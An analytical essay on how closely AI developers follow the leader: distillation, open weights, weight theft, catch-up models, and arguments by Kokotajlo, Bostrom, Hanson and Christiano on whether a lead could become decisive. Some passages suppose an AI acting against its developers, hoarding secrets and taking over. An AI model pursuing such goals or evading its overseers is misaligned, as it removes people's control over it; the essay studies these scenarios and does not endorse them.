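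The closest rivals of a leading American developer are other American developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at the top of Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, tied with Claude Fable 5.1. For released models, the closest competitor's lag, which is the one that matters to a developer hoping to dominate, was therefore close to zero.

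Two proofs suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are also close in their unreleased models. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture is that certain formulas that are easy to write down cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs on his blog that month, and both come with versions that a computer can check.

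Early in December, the two companies published a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They did not name the affected methods and are withholding how they found the weaknesses.

The announcement dates may make the companies look closer than they are. A company that expects a rival to publish can rush out a result it has been checking for weeks, and a joint statement gives both discoveries the same date even if one came much earlier. People also notice coincidences more than results that only one company achieved. Still, a company a year behind would have been unlikely to solve the same decades-old problem at almost the same time.

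Simultaneous discovery was common long before AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Rivals often start from the same published work, and Anthropic and OpenAI also hire from each other, so neither has to copy the other to keep up.

As with the atomic bomb, withholding a method does not hide that it exists. Any developer with a strong enough model now knows that some widely used cryptography has undiscovered weaknesses, and can search for them itself.

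### Published methods and published weights

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which showed other developers that a model could solve difficult problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI did not publish the training method, but DeepSeek matched o1-preview with R1 130 days later. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model.

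A follower that downloads another company's weights can start from a finished model and train it further. This skips pre-training, the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Downloadable weights also spread abilities to people who could never train a large model. An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

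American companies borrow from China in this way too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes Western companies training Chinese open-weight models further, which the licences allow. They find it harder to build on American models, because the best ones are closed and their owners restrict copying. Western companies may therefore get some American know-how through Chinese models that learned from American ones.

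This borrowing happens on a large scale. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March 2026. The best open-weight models available to Fireworks' customers are mostly Chinese.

### Independent work on fewer chips

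Chinese developers also make progress of their own, with much less money and compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million, according to CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models. CAISI nevertheless judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in 2026, though behind the best American models.

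A lack of chips and capital seems to have made Chinese AI developers more efficient. Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had led them to turn to better algorithms and engineering. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is rough.

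That is a far lower imitation cost than the 65% Mansfield found for ordinary products, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate covers training the finished model and leaves out experiments, failed attempts and salaries. OpenAI could probably also have trained a model as good as GPT-5 more cheaply by January, since training methods improve for everyone.

Much of this independent work still runs on American chips. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it trained on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type that American rules had allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, and smugglers have brought in banned ones. Because China makes so few good chips, losing access to foreign ones would slow its developers whether or not they copied American models.

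### How distillation works

Developers can also learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model.

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability. In ordinary training it sees one correct continuation and raises that token's probability. In distillation as Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it at Google in 2015, the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces this quantity:

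−Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 60%, "couch" 35% and "river" almost nothing. The student learns that "couch" is nearly as good an answer as "sofa", which a single correct example would not show.

Customers of a closed model usually receive only the text it produces. A company that wants to distil the model therefore sends it a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Text carries less information than the probabilities the closed model calculates for each possible next word, but enough answers can make up for much of the loss.

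Training a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers saves the most work on difficult problems. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good example, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. The student's developer avoids much of the search for something that works, as a firm does when it copies a product.

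DeepSeek compared the two methods in its 2025 paper on R1. It started with an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of problems from an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, it solved 73%. Both models were much smaller than R1, so the result doesn't show how much a large model gains from a teacher only slightly better than itself.

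Distillation also has limits. The student needs a good base model to use the teacher's answers, which is a form of absorptive capacity. It learns only from the teacher's outputs, and American companies often hide some of their models' reasoning from customers.

### The copying that Anthropic alleges

Distillation is a normal technique that American companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that break a provider's rules by hiding who they are. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations against four Chinese developers. An exchange is one request to Claude and its answer.

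| Company | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic puts the total at 44.8 million or more, across about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Some users reach Claude through "transfer stations", intermediary services that forward requests and hide their origin. Not everyone who uses such a service is distilling a model. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

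SCSP records only one denial, from Alibaba, and it concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips. The American government has supported the general charge. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, cites a White House memorandum of April 2026 which found that organisations based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July, according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), the Treasury secretary said that the government was finding traces of American models in many Chinese ones, and a White House adviser accused Moonshot of building a system to copy Claude Fable without detection.

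The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the companies gained. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba had eight times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's model is better. The counts also cover different periods and include only the activity Anthropic detected. But DeepSeek's experiment suggests that a few hundred thousand good examples can make a large difference, so the alleged exchanges by Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot are more than enough to have helped them.

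### How much of China's progress is home-grown?

Benchmark scores cannot show how followers caught up, because two models can give the same answers after learning them in different ways. SCSP puts the American lead on Epoch AI's index at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic describes took place between April and June 2026, long after most of the gap had closed. But in January 2025 OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so earlier copying may have helped.

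Developers could measure how much distillation contributes by training a model twice, with and without the distilled answers, and comparing the results. Outsiders cannot do this because they don't know what was in the training data.

Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and calls Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating AI agents home-grown. He therefore expects that stopping illicit distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. SCSP also acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains.

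Sequoia Capital agrees that distillation does not explain everything, but argues that it shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the frontier. The two views are compatible, because almost everything a Chinese model can do might come from Chinese work even if copying accounts for much of how close it is to the leader. For example, if a follower is four months behind and copying saved it three months, it would be seven months behind without copying.

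Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. It would benefit commercially from both, so its own figures are not enough to support the argument. The different forms of borrowing are also hard to separate, since a developer may build a single model with smuggled chips, distilled answers and staff who once worked in California.

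### Stealing the weights

A thief who obtained a leader's weights would have the model without having to train it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up about 1.1 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and is far less data than Chinese hackers have taken from the Pentagon.

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined this risk in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways attackers might get at a model's weights, including through software, hardware, buildings and employees. They also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They concluded that protection against those states would require much more investment over the following years.

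The best-known leaks of weights happened after the weights had left the developer's own computers, and did not involve foreign spies. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

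Unlike distillation, theft can reach an unreleased model. A follower that was months behind could draw level with the leader in a day, or even move ahead of every model on sale to the public. It would still need enough chips to run the model, and it would lack the training data and methods for building the next one. The stolen copy would also age, as Slater's knowledge of the water frame did. Anthropic released three Fable models of increasing strength between June and November 2026, so a copy of the first would have been out of date within months.

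A thief can also improve a stolen model with further training, or train another model on its answers, with no limit on the number of questions. Theft would therefore help most where the follower is already strong, as with East Germany's spying.

### What would happen if the leaders slowed down?

Followers that rely on copying need someone ahead of them to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that anyone considering a slowdown of American AI should ask how large the gap would be after the slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a part built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning experts, training tasks bought from American companies, and help that Chinese researchers get from American models.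 They think distillation deserves the most attention because its effect is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to reduce.

Suppose a follower is four months behind and every leader stops. If the follower can advance at the leaders' old pace through its own work, it catches up in four months. At half that pace it needs eight months, and at a quarter it needs 16. Distillation can shorten these times, because the follower can still copy the leaders' existing models. It helps much less in getting past them, because the follower's model would then have to be better than the one it learns from. How soon a follower would take the lead during a pause therefore depends mostly on how fast it can advance on its own, which its current lag does not measure.

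The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that if American companies agreed to a partial slowdown, releasing new models more slowly while continuing some of their work in private, they would probably also slow open-weight developers elsewhere. The essay calls this speculation. The slowdown would have this effect only if followers got much of their progress from released models and nobody stole the private ones.

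Others think the United States could slow down safely for reasons other than distillation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies mainly on the American advantage in compute. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people misread China's abilities when they expect it to win if the United States slows down. The title refers to the large Soviet missile lead that many Americans feared around 1960, which turned out not to exist.

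The home-grown share may also grow as AI does more of the research. CNAS reports that MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distillation, says an earlier version of its M2.7 model helped train M2.7. If a copied ability makes a follower's own researchers more productive, the follower keeps that benefit after it loses access to the leader's model. The leader would then gain less by cutting off distillation late than by cutting it off early.

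## Does faster progress make a lead larger or shorter?

As AI does more of the research, both leaders and followers may advance much faster. Faster progress will probably shorten the leader's lead in time but widen the gap in capability between leader and follower. How much the lead and the gap change depends mainly on whether copying speeds up as much as invention does.

### A simple model of catching up

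The usual starting point is the model in Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They wanted to explain why education is worth more when technology is changing. Better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier, probably because they could judge which ones would be profitable. The model compares the technology firms use with the best that exists. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) adapted it to countries trying to catch up with a leader.

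Call the leader's level of technology T and the follower's A. The leader improves at a constant rate g. Each year the follower closes a fraction c of the remaining gap, which is its catch-up rate:

yearly increase in T = g × T

yearly increase in A = c × (T − A)

As in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the follower speeds up as it falls behind, until it too is growing at rate g and the ratio between them stops changing. At that point c × (T − A) equals g × A, and dividing both sides by c × A gives:

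T/A = 1 + g/c

Growing at rate g for L years multiplies T by e^(gL), so the same gap in years is:

time lead = ln(1 + g/c) / g

The follower therefore never catches up while the leader keeps moving. The gap closes only if the leader's technology stops improving.

The table uses a catch-up rate of 0.25 a year, chosen only for illustration. At that rate, a follower would take about 2.8 years to halve its gap with a leader that had stopped improving. Growth compounds continuously, so g = 3 means improving about twentyfold a year.

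| g | Leader's technology doubles every | Leader's level relative to follower's | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 1.12 times | 3.8 years |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 2.2 times | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 2.8 months | 13 times | 10 months |

When progress becomes a hundred times faster, the time lead falls by about three quarters, but the leader goes from 12% more advanced than the follower to 13 times as advanced. Measuring only the time lead would therefore make the follower seem to be catching up when it is falling further behind.

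### What if copying speeds up too?

If c rises in proportion to g, the ratio g/c stays the same, and the leader remains 12% ahead in capability at every speed of progress. But its time lead falls from 3.8 years to four and a half months when progress is ten times faster, and to two weeks when it is a hundred times faster.

Nelson and Phelps first tried the opposite assumption, that copying always takes the same amount of time, so the follower stays a fixed number of years behind. A constant lag of 3.8 years would put the leader 3.1 times ahead at g = 0.3 and more than 80,000 times ahead at g = 3. They found a constant lag unreasonable because people who are further behind gain more from adopting new techniques, so they should adopt them sooner.

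Some delays are hard to shorten, even for a motivated follower. Epoch AI points out that a company that knew exactly how to reproduce a rival's new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. A fixed delay like this adds to the time lead. At g = 0.03 an extra three months hardly matters, but at g = 3 it doubles the capability gap.

Keeping c constant is also generous to the follower in one respect. With the leader 13 times ahead and c at 0.25, the follower would each year absorb new technology worth three times everything it already had. In Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, the alternative is a "logistic" model, in which being far behind makes copying harder. In its simplest form:

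growth rate of A = c × (1 − A/T)

Copying can then never make the follower grow faster than c. With c at 0.25, a follower that only copies can keep up with a leader growing at 0.03 but not with one growing at 0.3. It keeps falling further behind the faster leader, and its lag eventually grows by two months every year. In this case faster progress makes the lead both larger and longer.

Benhabib and Spiegel found that the logistic model fitted countries' productivity growth between 1960 and 1995 better than the original model. The data cover whole economies, many with poorly educated populations, so they do not show that a strong rival would fall behind in this way. A strong rival would start with a higher c and a smaller gap, but a sudden acceleration could push even a capable follower past the point where it can keep up.

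### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, used the idea of faster progress to argue that a fairly short lead in AI, of 0.3 to 3 years, might be enough to dominate the world. Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo began with a prediction he had heard from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years when it is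 100 times faster.

The German example is less clear than it looks, because a 1939 army fighting in 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts. But Kokotajlo also cited warships, since the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

He still had to explain how one developer could get so far ahead when the rest of the world was inventing more. He used a simple model in which several projects make discoveries and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the discoverer can use a hoarded one, unless another project finds it independently. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with. If having more ideas also helps it discover new ones, its advantage grows, even though the other projects together discover far more.

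Kokotajlo thought a leading project could operate on investors' money for about five years without selling anything that revealed its secrets. Given Christiano's prediction, he put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30% or more. In one of his scenarios, a year's lead shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so his figure requires either faster progress or a longer lead.

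### Two cars and a strong wind

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 more ideas than its closest rival, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times faster, the rival gains 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 more ideas than the rival.

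He illustrated this with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if every project hoards all its ideas, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in time stays the same.

Kokotajlo then supposed that only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90% are public. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply because both are soon fast enough to cover that distance in a moment. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

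Public ideas have much the same effect as making the catch-up rate in the earlier model rise in proportion to the speed of progress. If a tenth of what the leader knows is secret and the follower has no secrets of its own, the leader's level is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the follower's, however fast progress is.

However, shrinking time leads do not settle the matter, because on Kokotajlo's own reasoning the lead needed for dominance shrinks too. His rule effectively keeps the required capability gap constant. At 3% growth, a 30-year lead is a gap of about 2.5 times, and at g = 3 the leader opens the same gap in 3.6 months. The table compares the lead his rule requires with the leads the model produces:

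| g | Lead needed | Lead if c stays at 0.25 | Lead if c rises in step with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30 years | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.3 | 3 years | 2.6 years | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 3.6 months | 10 months | 2 weeks |

If copying speeds up as much as progress, the leader never has more than about an eighth of the lead it needs for dominance, and Kokotajlo was right to withdraw the argument. If the catch-up rate stays at 0.25, the leader falls far short of that lead at the historical speed but easily exceeds it when progress is a hundred times faster, so his original conclusion would be correct for the fastest case.

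The threshold of 2.5 times is only a conversion of his 30 years, and the true threshold is unknown. Military technology has often improved much faster than 3% a year, so the gap between the armies of 1910 and 1939 was probably larger than 2.5 times. Even a threshold of ten times would not change the result for the fastest case, where the leader is 13 times ahead if c is constant.

Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the research that mattered at the start of several years of rapid progress would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. By the simple calculation above, a company with 30% of its knowledge secret would be only 43% ahead. It would need to keep about 60% secret to be 2.5 times ahead, unless its private ideas also made it much better at finding new ones.

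### Would leaks and spying keep up?

In 2019 Kokotajlo expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying. Spies still have to work their way into an organisation, and employees still change jobs or talk too much at about the same rate. A reader of his retraction similarly argued that if a company makes discoveries faster while its ability to keep secrets stays the same, it can accumulate more discoveries before any leak out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of time leads.

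Kokotajlo returned to the question in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. He argued to Davidson that if China were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as before to take apart a Chinese product and work out how to make it, so the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. He also expected fewer leaks once AIs had replaced the human researchers who knew the secrets, because a company could stop its AIs from leaking more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people.

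Davidson replied that if AI made designing a product 100 times faster, it should speed up copying just as much, since a copier does the same kind of work with more clues. He accepted that spying would decline but thought it accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads. In his view, OpenAI's decision to sell and publicise its reasoning model o1 had probably helped its rivals more than spies had.

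Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed mostly because they made different assumptions about the followers' AI. Kokotajlo pictured human engineers trying to copy the work of vastly more capable machines, while Davidson pictured similar machines on both sides. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up by a factor of almost 100 if the followers had equally good AI. A follower whose AI was six months behind would fall between these two cases.

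How much a six-month lead matters depends on how much AI improves in that time. Davidson estimated that, in an extremely rapid acceleration, six months could bring a millionfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more clearly. He accepted that, with a gap that large, Germany, for example, might be unable to copy American products quickly enough using Chinese AI. But German companies might be able to use American AI instead, especially if several American developers were competing for customers.

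So c is unlikely to be a constant. A follower with AI almost as good as the leader's could copy quickly and stay close, while one well behind would copy slowly and fall further behind. East German espionage had a milder version of this effect, with stolen information helping most in industries that were already near the West German level. If AI works the same way, the size of the lead when progress accelerates matters a great deal, whereas in the original model any two followers with the same c end up equally far behind the leader.

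### Which kind of lead gives power?

In a contest at a given moment, the capability gap matters more than the time lead. Being only ten months behind doesn't help an army if its opponent's weapons are 13 times as effective. A reader suggested to Kokotajlo that the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas. He replied "Maybe" and said there was probably a better version of his model that worked this way.

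The time lead still matters because it sets how long the leader is the only one with a particular weapon or technique, and using that advantage takes time. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and for most of that time the United States had too few bombs to exploit it. A ten-month monopoly would be even less useful if factories, soldiers and governments kept working at their present speed, but it could be long enough if the same AI also sped up manufacturing.

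A single ratio like T/A also leaves out thresholds. A developer slightly ahead in mathematics might be the only one able to break a widely used code, which would give it a large advantage. A country with far worse technology than the leader could still deter an attack if it had enough nuclear missiles to destroy the leader's cities, unless the leader found a way to stop the missiles.

### What happens when followers invent for themselves

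Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and the follower in them never invents anything. Whelan (2014), in *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, a set of economics lecture slides, adds a rate i at which the follower improves through its own work. The gap then settles at:

T/A = 1 + (g − i)/c

With g at 0.3 and c at 0.25, a follower that only copies ends up with the leader at 2.2 times its level, a lag of 2.6 years. If the follower also improves by 0.15 a year on its own, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the lag to 1.6 years. If its own rate of invention matches the leader's, the gap closes completely. If the leader stops all copying, c falls to zero and the gap grows without limit, unless the follower invents as fast as the leader.

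Ideas may also become harder to find, which would slow the leader first because it has already made the easier discoveries. A lower g means a smaller capability gap. But a reader of Kokotajlo's retraction pointed out that each new line of research has its own easy discoveries. Progress might then come in bursts, with different developers ahead in different fields, and the model's steady ratio would be at best an average.

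In the model, a leader that deliberately slows down can lengthen its time lead. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI might be to slow American AI. If the leader slows from g = 3 to g = 1.5 and the follower only copies, with c at 0.25, the capability gap falls from 13 times to 7 times. But the time lead grows from 10 months to 16, because both sides are moving more slowly.

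Kokotajlo also wants developers to publish their research methods, which should raise c. If that doubled c to 0.5, the capability gap would fall to a factor of 4 and the time lead to 11 months. The follower would be much closer in capability than before the slowdown but slightly further behind in months, so anyone who looked only at the time lead would conclude that the policy had failed to help followers catch up.

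### How could anyone measure the catch-up rate?

If a follower only copies and its lag is steady, its catch-up rate is c = g/(T/A − 1), where g is the leader's rate of progress and T/A is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. For Soviet memory chips, a four-year lag while the leader's capability quadrupled every three years gives a c of about 0.09 per year. In AI, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, so g is about 2.1 per year. A follower four months behind would have a c of about 2.1, and one eight months behind about 0.7.

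By these figures, AI developers catch up many times faster than Soviet chipmakers did, but the comparison is very rough. It counts everything the followers invented themselves as copying. If a follower's own work provided half the leader's rate of progress, its c would be half as large. The answer also depends on the measure used. Given the trends that Comin and Mestieri found, c for poor countries would be high if measured by adoption lags and low if measured by intensity of use.

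Researchers would need to follow the same rivals through slow and fast progress to answer the more important question of whether c rises when progress speeds up. Suppose the doubling time for AI tasks fell from seven months to four, and a follower ended up four months behind. The lag would have started at about four and a half months if c had stayed the same, or at seven months if c had risen in step with progress. Researchers could probably detect a three-month fall from published estimates, but not a half-month one, because the measured lags of leading open-weight models already differ by about two months.

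Developers' private records would give better dates than public releases do. Researchers could also study what happens when a leader suddenly stops publishing its methods or cuts off a rival's access, and how long attempts at copying take. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

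An experiment could test the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson more directly. Researchers could ask several teams to reproduce the same recent software, giving some teams the newest AI model, some a model six months older and some no AI. Other teams could design comparable software from scratch under the same three conditions. If the newest model sped up design much more than the older one sped up copying, a leader could expect its capability gap to widen as AI took over more of the work.

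## Would rivals copy an AI's advantage before it became decisive?

A company or government might use a leading AI to dominate its rivals. An AI might also act against its own developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Rivals could try to catch up in either case, but a copy of a hostile AI might be hostile too. Most of the debate has been about whether rivals would have time to catch up.

### Bostrom on when a front-runner wins

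In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared the leading project's head start over its closest rival with the time it would need to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. If this transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes many years, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. If it takes months, he thought either outcome was possible.

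In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, and the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. Bostrom's climb would have to be very quick to leave every rival behind, and present trends look slower than that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The six months between those two points are twice the Chinese lag. But the extrapolation stops at automated research, and much of Bostrom's climb could come after that.

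Katja Grace pointed out in her online discussion of the book that, until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world must then be improving about as fast as the AI, so the leader would probably have close rivals when its climb began.

Bostrom also thought an AI might protect a lead better than people could. Secrets leak from companies and governments partly because their staff have interests of their own, while many copies of one AI might share a single goal. An AI might also take bigger risks. One participant in Grace's discussion doubted that the United States would have gambled on even odds of supremacy or destruction, but thought an AI might.

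### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations by many firms. Firms sell their innovations, license them or fail to keep them secret, so each firm benefits from what the others discover. Hanson thought it very unlikely that a single project would outgrow the rest of the world, because it would have to improve faster by itself than everyone else did while trading with each other.

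Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter more. An AI that could improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and would have little need to trade. He also doubted that different AIs could share much of what they had learned, because each would store it in its own internal form.

Events have mostly supported Hanson on sharing. Developers use similar designs, and distillation works between different companies' models because the answers are ordinary text. The leading models have come from large companies that sell access to them, which gives rivals something to study. Yudkowsky was closer to right about where AI's abilities would come from. Today's models learned a very wide range of skills from a few general training methods, and they now do part of the research that improves them. Neither man's view of what happens next has been properly tested, because people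 still direct that research.

### Christiano on close followers

Paul Christiano expects AI to become very powerful, but he expects the leader to have close followers when it does. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of informal notes, reconstructs his reasoning. The followers' AI will be almost as capable, so they can resist with some success. They will also soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader will have advanced further by then. The notes suggest that even Christiano would expect a single winner if an AI able to improve itself suddenly appeared in a world with nothing comparable.

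In Grace's discussion, Christiano argued that even a 10,000-fold increase in productivity would give a project with a $1 billion budget only a modest share of the world's output, about $10 trillion. A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Budgets have grown since 2014, and a company spending $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold increase to produce the same $10 trillion.

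Christiano doubted that such a company could make up the difference by theft. He thought governments were much more likely to seize the company's assets than the company was to steal theirs without serious consequences. The possibility of seizure protects the world less against a state than against a company, because no higher authority can confiscate a state's assets.

He did see one way a small project might win. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could hold 90% of the resources that mattered. He thought this unlikely, particularly if people saw it coming. Governments and investors now expect AI research to be very valuable, so a surprise on that scale is harder to imagine than it was in 2014.

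A leader could still beat close followers by crossing a threshold first. The notes on Issawiki describe an AI that improves gradually until it reaches a certain level of general ability, and then improves very suddenly. A rival one month short of that level would have a good ordinary model, but one far weaker than the leader's. The rival would also be only a month from its own jump, so the leader would have to use its advantage within that month.

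### Is AI-run research widening the leads?

If AI does the research, a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, so a small lead could grow. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in July, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means roughly that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude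 model then graded how automated it was.

The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic's own models did the grading. The increase is more convincing, since models that scored August too high presumably scored February too high as well. But the share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster the work goes.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models and studies their risks, tried to measure the speed. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

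| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the speed doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

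The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 might mean that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers, but METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. OpenAI was still level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's own index in October, so the acceleration had not produced a clear lead among released models.

Estimates that leave out unreleased models may understate the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's figure of 1.9 times is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 because it includes newer internal models. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied at least a doubling of each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Doubling each researcher's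 output would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because research also depends on experiments that need scarce chips.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and it saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration.

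### Secrecy and help for imitators

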